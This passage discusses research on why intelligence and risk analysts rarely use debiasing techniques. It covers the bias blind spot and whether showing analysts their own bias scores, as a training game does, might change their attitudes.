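More recently, Coulthart and two colleagues surveyed analysts at a US fusion centre, an office where different agencies share information about threats. In a post about the results, Coulthart wrote that most analysts think structured techniques are useful, "just not for them". The sample was small, but the answer makes sense if people generally think they are less biased than others and so see debiasing aids as something for their colleagues. Heerma van Voss and colleagues suggest that this belief is one reason few risk analysts use debiasing techniques,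 along with doubts about whether the techniques work.

If they are right, telling analysts that maps reduce bias is a poor way to get them to draw maps. Showing each analyst her own score on a test of bias might work better. The training game already does this, and in both training studies trained people rated themselves as less superior to others, compared with either their own ratings before the training or those of untrained people. The change was small among the risk analysts and students, and nobody has checked whether it makes analysts more willing to use a structured technique.
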